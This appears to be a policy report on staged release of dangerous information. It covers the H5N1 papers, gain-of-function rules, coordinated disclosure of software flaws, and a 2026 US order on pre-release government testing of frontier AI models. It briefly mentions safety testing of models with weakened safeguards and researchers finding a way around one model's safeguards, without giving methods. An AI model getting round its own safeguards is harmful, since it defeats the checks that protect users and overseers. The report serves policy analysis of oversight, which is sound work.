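When a company notices that it has departed from the plan, the main consequence is delay. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard to judge the results. The company then needs a new submission, even though the FDA had agreed to the retraining. If a company doesn't notice a departure, patients depend on monitoring after release and on the company's ability to restore the previous version. The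 guidance includes a rollback plan in its questions for companies to consider, but doesn't require one.

Other regulators are adopting similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on them. Under the EU's AI Act, changes that the provider defined in advance don't need a new assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A vague definition would exempt more unforeseen changes, including dangerous ones.

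Generative AI makes such definitions harder to write. A company can list in advance most of what it should measure for an alarm, which either sounds or doesn't, but software that writes free text can change in far more ways. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and asked the public how it should evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

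## The bird flu papers and the attempt at restricted publication

In 2011 two research groups made versions of a deadly bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as a stand-in for people. Both groups wrote papers explaining how. The US government asked two journals to print the conclusions without the methods, and promised to look for a way to send the methods to scientists who needed them. The government never found a way to do this, and in 2012 the journals published revised versions of both papers with the methods included. American officials have since tried to examine such research before funding it.

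### The request to withhold the methods

The virus, H5N1, spreads easily among birds but rarely among people. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases, 364 of them fatal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Before the two papers, nobody knew whether the virus could come to spread easily among mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid both groups to find out. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature* in London, and Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science* in Washington.

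The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. Its scientists, lawyers and security experts advise the government on biological research that others could misuse. In 2005 the board had supported full publication of papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. This time it recommended leaving out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reported that, according to board members, this was the first such recommendation.

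The board's advice was not binding. The health department endorsed it but had no authority over publishers, and had previously failed to persuade another journal not to publish a worrying paper. *Nature* and *Science* chose to wait. According to the NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the editors would consider omitting the data only if influenza researchers and health officials around the world could get the full results some other way. At the time, there was no system for distributing them.

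Nobody had set a time limit on the review. The board began in October 2011, and the papers came out seven and eight months later, in May and June 2012. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers agreed to stop experiments of this kind for 60 days to give governments time to think, but the pause lasted a year.

### Why the board changed its mind

In February 2012 the WHO brought together a small group of influenza and public health experts, who recommended publishing both papers in full. The authors presented new data at the meeting and later revised their manuscripts. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to read the new versions, question the authors and hear a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

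The majority gave its reasons in the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). It no longer thought the papers would help someone do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. It thought the results could improve the monitoring of wild viruses and the choice of vaccine strains. It also worried that other countries would see the United States as hoarding health information and stop cooperating.

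The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about what Fouchier's experiments had found as well as about how much risk to accept. They thought his viruses did spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain, so the paper could help someone cause harm quite soon. They also doubted the benefits, because viruses in nature might evolve along other paths. In its November report, the board admitted that such assessments "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments".

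One dissenter, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH that the review process had been flawed and said that the board had "kicked the can down the road" on the policy questions. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* also printed NIH's reply that the agenda was meant to provide the most rigorous scientific review possible. (Osterholm directs CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota centre that published the story.)

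Both camps on the board still saw a critical need for a way to share sensitive results selectively, and the majority expected papers to appear "in the very near future" that would need one. When members asked in March about the government's search for one, officials said they were still exploring the options. In November the board wrote that no such mechanism existed. The only choices were for a researcher to publish a result openly or for the government to classify it.

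### Why nobody built the channel

Restricted publication would have been staged access for a scientific paper, with trusted partners getting the methods and everyone else getting the summary. The NSABB wanted to include researchers and health officials with "a legitimate need to know", but someone had to decide who qualified. If American officials decided, a laboratory in a country with H5N1 on its farms would have had to ask the US government for information about its own outbreak. The United States would have had to accept recipients it might not trust if the decision went to an international body.

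An international agreement made this worse. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, countries share virus samples and in return get a share of the benefits from research on them. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of these countries might have considered restricting the results a breach of the agreement and sent fewer samples. Fewer samples could have damaged the influenza monitoring that the restricted channel was meant to protect.

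Secrecy would also have been hard to keep. By early 2013 people had caught H5N1 in at least 15 countries, so a useful list of recipients would have included many people under many legal systems. Classification would have allowed the government to punish leaks, but most of the foreign scientists who needed the methods could not have received classified American documents. Without classification, the government would have had to rely on confidentiality agreements, which are difficult to enforce abroad. A single recipient could have leaked the methods, as one leaked Ralph Merkle's cipher paper in 1989.

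Freedom-of-information law was another obstacle. In the United States, anyone may request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Classified records are exempt, but these papers were unclassified. If the government had stored the omitted methods to distribute them, it might have had to give them to anyone who asked. A journal or a private institute could have stored them instead, but the government would then have had less control over who received them.

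Under American export rules, publishing the methods openly could require less paperwork than sending them to one foreign health ministry. The rules exempt fundamental research, meaning work that scientists ordinarily publish and share. According to the Congressional Research Service, research loses this exemption if the government has required a review before publication for national security reasons. The researcher may then need a licence to send the results abroad, or even to explain them to a foreign colleague in the same laboratory.

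The journals were also losing interest in restricted publication. *Nature* commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured full publication. Its editors then decided that in future they would not consider removing key details from any paper or limiting access to selected readers.

### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government treated Fouchier's sending the paper to *Science* as an export of controlled technology from the European Union and demanded that he apply for a licence. He objected that this was censorship, and CIDRAP reported in a headline of 17 April 2012 that he planned to "flout" the law. He applied under protest later that month, and the government granted the licence within days.

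Ron Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to challenge the Dutch government's position that he needed an export licence to publish his bird flu research. European export rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but in 2013 a Dutch court agreed with the government that neither exemption covered this work. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the exemptions applied.

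The Dutch government had the legal power to stop publication, which the American government lacked even though it had funded the research. But the Dutch government also acted late, demanding the licence only after the paper was finished and editors and reviewers abroad had read a version of it.

### Was it too late to protect anyone?

Osterholm and the other dissenters wanted to withhold Fouchier's methods even at that stage. Other critics thought the argument over publication had started too late to matter. By the time the NSABB saw the papers, the viruses were in laboratory freezers and Fouchier had described his main result at a conference in Malta. Restricting the papers could make the experiments harder to copy, but it could not prevent an accidental escape. The board itself wrote that reviewers should identify such problems early in the research, not when a manuscript is ready.

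The Congressional Research Service reports that NIH did not know its grants had produced dual-use results until the groups submitted their papers. But NIH should have anticipated the possibility, because it had paid the researchers to find out which genetic changes would make H5N1 more transmissible. A reviewer could have seen from that aim that success might be dangerous.

Supporters of publication argued that secrecy could also harm people. If health officials knew which mutations to look for, they might notice a dangerous strain in poultry before it reached people, and vaccine makers could prepare for it. This hope had some basis, because each mutation in Fouchier's paper had been found separately in wild viruses.

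The dissenters replied that laboratories could not detect a highly transmissible virus in real time, and that concentrating on a few known changes might distract them from others. Kawaoka himself thought it more important to look for dangerous traits than for specific changes. This weakens the claim that the exact details were urgently needed for monitoring, but not the case for free exchange between researchers. The dissenters had the better argument about the immediate benefits. The majority was probably right that a restriction would have lost the United States some cooperation abroad. Without a working channel for sharing the methods selectively, withholding them would also have kept them from health officials.

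### Review before funding

The White House released its first general policy on such research just before the March 2012 meeting. It told federal agencies to review the life science projects they funded for seven types of experiment on listed pathogens and toxins. NIH checked 785 projects that used them and found ten of concern, seven of which involved influenza. It agreed on precautions with the researchers in each case. If precautions were not enough, an agency could ask researchers to withhold details voluntarily, classify the work or stop funding it.

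A 2014 policy required universities and other institutions that receive federal money to find and manage this research themselves. That October the government also paused funding for some experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for research that could make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. A panel of officials had to review such a proposal before the department funded it. *Science* reported in 2019 that the panel had approved work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier.

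A 2024 policy merged and widened these rules. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research (research that gives an organism new or stronger abilities) until a new policy was in place.

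The 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing it. The White House released the policy on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. The delay harmed scientists whose projects were on hold.

### The rules at the end of 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces all earlier policies. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, such as work that makes a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment and could seriously harm society. Research that only might have such a result is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research and can still receive federal funding after a review.

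1. Before applying, the lead researcher decides whether the project falls into either category and attests to this in writing. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution write a first analysis of risks and benefits.
2. If the agency is interested, they write a full assessment and a plan that changes the experiments so that they will not produce a prohibited result.
3. A single independent body, which serves all the agencies, reviews the project and makes a recommendation. It should take no more than 90 days from receiving the materials "to the extent practicable", or 30 days for emergencies and national security.
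4. The agency decides whether to fund the project. If the research later seems to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientists must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

The last step is necessary because nobody can fully predict an experiment's results from a grant proposal. The 90 days are only a target, and if they pass without a recommendation, the project still can't be funded.

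The trigger has also become harder to apply. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that the earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy looks at the possible consequences of the research. This closes the loophole for dangerous experiments on unlisted organisms, but researchers must now judge whether experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of a bad outcome, and they can lose up to five years of federal funding if they judge wrongly. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), experts return to an argument from 2012, warning that the restrictions could leave the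 country less prepared for outbreaks.

The ban covers only federally funded research, and the government says it would need a new law to stop privately funded work. Institutions with federal life science funding must still report their privately funded projects in these categories every year. Other institutions are only encouraged to follow similar procedures. Purely computational research is outside the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern, so more depends on other protections, such as the biology safeguards on AI models. The policy suggests that journals consider stricter review of papers, but it creates no way to share methods left out of published papers.

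The policy, dated 20 July 2026, gave the agencies 90 days to set up the review body (until 18 October) and 120 days to issue guidance to institutions (until 17 November). It is unclear whether they met either deadline. Another passage of the policy gives departments 180 days for their guidance, until mid-January 2027. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects flagged under the 2025 order stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements. Unless it has done so, some scientists on those projects have been waiting for about a year and a half.

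## Disclosure deadlines and early-warning lists for software flaws

People who look for security flaws in software have several channels for sharing dangerous details with a few people before everyone else, which influenza researchers lacked in 2012. Someone who finds a flaw that attackers could use normally reports it privately to the vendor (the company or volunteer project that maintains the software). The vendor then has a fixed period to write a patch and get it to users, after which the finder publishes the details whether or not a patch exists. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and in the United States nobody needs an official's permission for it.

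### Three deadlines

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch. If it does, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch. For example, if the vendor releases a patch on day 47, the team publishes on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team normally publishes the details that day.

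The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports from finders to vendors, which is especially useful when one flaw affects many companies' products. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a shorter deadline of 45 days. Many organisations package their own versions of the free operating system Linux, called distributions. Their security staff learn of a flaw through the linux-distros mailing list just before it becomes public, so that they can all have the patch ready. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the rules for the list.

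| | Normal period | Extension | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days | 14 days, if the patch will be ready by then | 7 days, plus up to 3 |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Negotiable, for example if a technical standard must change | Usually shorter |
| linux-distros | 14 days at most, preferably under 7 | None | No separate period |

Google (2015) introduced the 14-day extension after complaints about awkward timing, such as a deadline that fell two days before one vendor's monthly patches were due. By July 2025, the team had made exceptions beyond this extension in only 10 of 2,103 cases, according to Google Project Zero (2019), which the team has since updated. The longest exception, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in the design of computer processors.

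Since July 2025 Project Zero has also announced, within about a week of each report, which product has a flaw and when the deadline expires, without giving technical details. Willis (2025) explains that a chip maker may patch its software long before phone makers pass the patch on to their customers, and phone makers can learn from the announcement to expect it. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 57 reports from 2026 that vendors had resolved by 3 November, and for 46 of them the team doesn't know when the first user's device received the patch.

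### How often patches arrive in time

Google Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws between February 2015, when its 14-day extension began, and July 2025. Vendors patched 1,629 of them (85 percent) within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. The team published the other 60 without a patch. Its reported success rate of 96.9 percent counts patches made during the extension as meeting the deadline.

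Four out of five flaws that missed the 90-day deadline had a patch within the next two weeks. This suggests that vendors plan their work around the deadline, much as drug approvals cluster just before the FDA's target dates. For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date, and many patches took over six months, while some never came. The team mentions one vendor that became 40 percent faster over seven years and another that doubled the frequency of its updates. Google picked these examples, and vendors may have had other reasons to speed up, but patches came much faster than the six months or more that many had taken before.

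The record for 2026 is worse. By 3 November, 46 of the year's reports had passed day 90. Vendors had resolved 37 of them on time and 3 during the extension. The other 6, or 13 percent, were still open, though one was only a day or two late. Five of the 6 were in Google's own Android system and Pixel phones. These are small numbers, but they show that a strict deadline doesn't guarantee a patch, even when the finder and the vendor work for the same company.

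### Who is under pressure

When release goes ahead unless the government objects in time, as in the FDA's 30-day review of drug trials, the deadline puts pressure on the reviewer. The executive order's 30-day window for AI models would do the same if release were its default. In coordinated disclosure, the finder has already examined the software before the period begins, so the pressure falls on the vendor, which has to act because its customers will soon learn that its product is unsafe.

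Disclosure deadlines put pressure in a better place than FDA review does, because a software vendor can end the danger by writing a patch, while a drug company can do little to speed up its reviewers. But when a vendor misses a deadline, the harm falls mostly on users, who had no part in the delay.

Google Project Zero gives two reasons for publishing anyway. Attackers often find the same flaws independently, so users may be in danger even if the finder says nothing. Turning a published report into a working attack also takes so much skill that anyone who can do it could probably find other flaws to use. CERT/CC adds that without responsible disclosure, frustrated finders tend to publish on their own to force vendors to act.

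Attackers can now use AI to produce a working attack on a newly discovered flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Keeping a flaw secret for a long time therefore protects users less than it used to, but publishing it before a patch is available is also more dangerous.

### Microsoft's early-warning programme

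Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers study the patches to find the flaws they fix, then attack customers who haven't installed them. The Microsoft Active Protections Program, which began in 2008, gives security companies details of the flaws before the patches are released, so that their products can detect and block such attacks from the first day.

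Members must make defensive products for their own customers, may not sell tools for attacking computers, and must sign a confidentiality agreement. They receive a technical description of each flaw and advice on detecting attacks. Some have also received proof-of-concept code, a small program that demonstrates the flaw. Ordinary members normally get this material 24 hours before the patches are released, and the most trusted get it five days before.

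Microsoft has had trouble with leaks from its early-warning list. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking the confidentiality agreement after code for a Windows flaw appeared online.

The suspected leak of 2025 did far more damage. SharePoint is Microsoft software that organisations use to store and share documents, often on their own servers. In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated flaws in it at a hacking competition in Berlin. Microsoft released patches on 8 July and later traced the first attempted attacks to 7 July. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, the security company that runs the competition, said programme members had received the details in three waves, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Childs concluded that someone had leaked them. The patches were also incomplete, and Microsoft issued new ones later that month. Attackers broke into more than 400 organisations,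 and Microsoft blamed three groups based in China.

The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a leak from the programme. Attackers could have found the flaws themselves, or learned of them from someone who knew about the Berlin demonstration. Microsoft did not publicly confirm a leak, but in August 2025 it limited what it gave members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. These members now get a general written description when the patches come out, instead of proof-of-concept code.

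The new limit depends on a member's country rather than the member's conduct. That makes some sense, since even an honest company might be legally required to tell its government what it had promised Microsoft it would keep secret. But those companies' customers, many of whom have nothing to do with espionage, now get protection later.

### The cost of one more partner

Adding a partner to an early-warning list protects more people but also adds a possible source of leaks. Suppose each partner has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking each month's details. With *n* partners, the chance of at least one leak that month is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 2 percent for 20 partners and about 10 percent for 100. Over a year of monthly releases, the chance rises to 21 percent for 20 partners and 70 percent for 100.

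If the security companies with the most customers join an early-warning list first, the hundredth member protects few people whom the others don't. It adds as much risk of a leak as the first, though, and a leak endangers everyone who uses the software. A small company can therefore be a poor addition even if it is as trustworthy as a large one. Programmes that give selected organisations early access to AI models, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, face the same trade-off.

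The linux-distros list admits only distributions that release fixes quickly, because a slow distribution's users would gain little from a week's notice. Openwall, which runs the list, requires a distribution to have released security fixes within 10 days of a flaw's publication for at least a year. The distribution must also have users outside its own organisation, and somebody already on the list or long active in the community must vouch for the applicant. Members may tell only colleagues who need to know. They may not send their customers even an unexplained fix early, since the fix could reveal the flaw. A member that leaks must tell the list at once and investigate.

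Project Zero avoids early-warning lists where it can and usually refuses to share reports with anyone but the vendor, because it has seen secret sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

### More flaws and shorter secrets

Openwall counted 7 reports to the linux-distros mailing list in January and February 2026 combined, and 22 in October alone. The count understates the increase in flaws because one report can cover several. The project behind curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, sent the list separate messages about four flaws in March and six in April, but announced 18 in a single message in June.

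These figures don't show how many of the flaws were found with AI, but maintainers blame AI for much of their extra work. In June one maintainer proposed a separate public mailing list for the "AI vulnpocalypse". Beucler, who works on security updates for the Debian distribution, suggested grouping announcements so that one project wouldn't send ten in a row. Some of the work is wasted. For example, the longest embargo (period of secrecy) on linux-distros in 2026 lasted 58 days and ended when someone published the report under the heading "AI slop".

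Many maintainers now doubt that embargoes are worth the trouble. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes a message from Jeremy Stanley, who was tempted to assume that others could easily discover any flaw found with AI, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. Coopersmith noted similar views among maintainers of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and of the software that looks up internet addresses.

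The Linux kernel's maintainers usually limit secrecy to 7 days, but their rules now require reporters to treat a flaw found with AI as public from the start, according to *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026). The maintainers reason that several researchers tend to find such a flaw within a single day, so an embargo would only delay the fix. The fix goes out publicly without an explanation of how to exploit the flaw, and the code that triggers the flaw stays private. The rule depends on reporters' honesty, since a reporter who wanted an embargo could avoid mentioning the AI.

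A public fix can reveal a flaw even without an explanation. jefftk's *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* describes a Linux flaw whose finder shared its significance with a closed list while the fix went through in the open. Someone else noticed the change, realised what it meant and made the flaw public, which ended the embargo. AI makes it easy to check every public change in this way. According to Openwall's record, two Linux embargoes in May 2026 that were supposed to last five or six days ended in less than four hours.

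GNOME (2026), a project that makes a desktop interface for Linux, compromised by cutting its deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from August 2026. It called the kernel's approach "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers who might feel they had to fix everything urgently. It also shortened the deadline because outside volunteers sometimes fix a GNOME flaw once it is public, so secrecy kept away people who might have helped. For a project like this, publication is useful mainly for attracting help and less for putting pressure on the vendor.

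Users also have to keep up with patches. In March the security company Mandiant found that patches came an average of seven days after attackers had a working exploit, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Nobody can install every patch at once, and some industrial systems are hard to patch at all. In August Nick Andersen, acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), called for "ruthless prioritization", according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

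### The government clearinghouse

The American government's response is a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury secretary 30 days, until 2 July 2026, to form it in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Gold Eagle is supposed to keep organisations from searching the same software twice, confirm that reported flaws are real, and help decide which patches come first. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

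The administration launched Gold Eagle in mid-July and said it was already receiving reports and prioritising patches, according to CyberScoop. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive found that the government had said very little about how Gold Eagle worked and that its value was still unclear.

Reports come in through VINCE, a system that CERT/CC already ran. Software ranks them, and CERT/CC's analysts then decide which ones to take through coordinated disclosure. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standard on disclosure, thinks that CERT/CC has too few analysts for this and that reports could wait weeks or months. Such delays would be especially harmful under CERT/CC's usual policy, because the 45 days before publication start with the initial report. If a report sat unread for 30 days, the vendor would have only 15 left to write the patch,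 unless CERT/CC postponed publication.

Gold Eagle also collects details of many unpatched flaws in one place, which makes it an attractive target for hackers. CISA, which helps run it, has already had keys to its Amazon cloud accounts exposed in a public code repository for six months, according to Luta Security.

Other experts questioned whether the government needed a new body. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, said that private companies were doing the job well and that Congress had given the public role to CISA, which the administration had since cut back. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard have started their own coordination projects. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, doubted that anyone would report a flaw to Gold Eagle first, but thought the government could be very useful in telling people which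 flaws mattered and what to do about them. That seems to be the government's most promising role, since officials know more than most vendors about whom foreign hackers are targeting. Moussouris also saw value in removing duplicate and false reports before they reach maintainers, and urged the Treasury to record a baseline now so that people could later judge whether Gold Eagle had helped.

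## The United States' 30-day window for frontier AI models, 2026

When President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, American officials were already testing AI models before release under voluntary agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department. The order added a 30-day window and gave the NSA a leading role, but left officials to write most of the rules over the summer. Anthropic and OpenAI both had powerful new models ready before the rules were ready.

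### Testing by agreement

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI a version with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what the model could do for someone who got past them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can take place in classified settings. The announcement mentions no deadline and no power to delay a release. A developer could apparently release its model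 whatever CAISI found, so the length of the tests mattered little.

The government took more interest in testing after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Center for American Progress traces the order to that announcement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

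CAISI's operating budget was $15 million a year, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million to do the work assigned to it in the president's AI plan, Axios reported in July.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already in the air, according to Lawfare.

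The draft called on developers to submit certain models at least 90 days before release. SiliconANGLE (2026) named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks among the draft's reported opponents, and OpenAI as a supporter. According to The Washington Times (2026), Trump told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" and that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quoted a source who gave a simpler reason, that Trump "just hates regulation". The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* reported that officials also disagreed about how much protection the new models called for.

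Some companies reportedly wanted a 14-day window. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, which Fortune (2026) described as shorter than some in the industry had expected. According to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, a news report reposted by the University of Georgia, senior aides persuaded the president that he couldn't put off a framework indefinitely, and they changed little in the text apart from the number of days.

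The order gives no reason for choosing 30 days, and nobody seems to have derived the figure from how long it takes to test a model. The order also provides no new money for testers, since section 5 makes the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations". The FDA's target dates, by contrast, came with fees to hire reviewers.

### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 gave the Treasury secretary, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme in consultation with several White House offices.

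Clause (a) directs these officials to "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) interprets "maintain" to mean that the benchmark will change as models improve. It also contrasts the secrecy with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria are public.

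The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray stresses in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that this puts an intelligence agency in charge of a decision that might have gone to a civilian body such as NIST. There is a good case for choosing the NSA, because few people in government know as much about attacking computers as its staff do. But the agency also breaks into foreign systems, so a model that finds unknown flaws is useful to it for the same reason it is dangerous in public hands. The NSA had a similar conflict of interest when it reviewed cryptography papers.

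Under clause (b)(i), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Framework* points out that in practice a developer with a strong model will have to ask, because it can't see the threshold. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A developer may therefore not find out whether its model is covered until it has spent heavily on training, whereas an exporter of encryption can use published numbers to work out, before writing any code, whether it faces a 30-day wait.

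Under clause (b)(ii), a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The framework must include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These rules matter to developers because they are giving several agencies access to their most valuable product at once.

Clause (b)(iii) lets the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order doesn't define "trusted partners" or include a rule for cases where the two sides disagree. Under the order, early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Section 2 adds that officials should help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations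 have far fewer security staff than the large technology companies that usually get access first.

Clause (c) disclaims mandatory licensing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets this as ruling out an FDA for AI, but also notes that a government benchmark is just what a compulsory scheme would need. The clause only prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licence requirement. It doesn't take away their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also means that nobody can enforce the order in court, so a developer whose review ran to day 40 couldn't sue over the 30-day limit.

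### Before the partners, not before the public

In the order's Federal Register text, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, and there is no limit on how long the public may wait after that. Many accounts get this wrong. Fortune reported that officials could vet models for up to a month "before their public release". The news report reposted by the University of Georgia makes the same mistake, as do some lawyers' summaries, including WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*.

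If a developer plans to give its partners a model on 1 October, it can give the government access from 1 September. If the partners use the model for six weeks, the public gets it in mid-November, about two and a half months after the government first had access. A business that had read about a 30-day review might have expected the public release on 1 October.

Thirty days is the maximum review period, and the order as written sets no minimum. If a developer hands over the model on 20 September, officials have 11 days before the partners get it, unless the developer agrees to move the date. WilmerHale is right that developers keep control over timing on paper and that the government has no veto.

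A developer also needs an answer under clause (b)(i) before it knows whether the window applies, and the order sets no deadline for that answer. If officials took three weeks to decide that a model was covered and then used the full 30 days, the review would take 51 days in total.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners, to defend computer systems. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

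At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

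Officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. The company said officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process set out in a statute, but that they had not followed such a process in this case.

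HSF Kramer calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier AI model. It groups the directive with the "is informed" letters that the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to impose a licence requirement on a single company. These letters take effect quickly and require no public rule, which is useful in an emergency, but other companies cannot tell whether they might receive one next.

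There were no agreed criteria for how serious a weakness had to be before officials should step in. One source told Axios that a common scale might have prevented the export controls. The Biden administration had required developers to share safety test results, including whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. Trump scrapped that requirement when he returned to office.

Outside reactions were mostly hostile, but the critics didn't agree on whom to blame. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who found it "baffling" that the government would loosen controls on chips for China while cutting close allies off from a model they used to protect critical systems. Yann LeCun, who used to run AI research at Meta, blamed the cutoff on Anthropic's years of "fear mongering".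 The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over its loss of access.

### The terms of return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a limited set of American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

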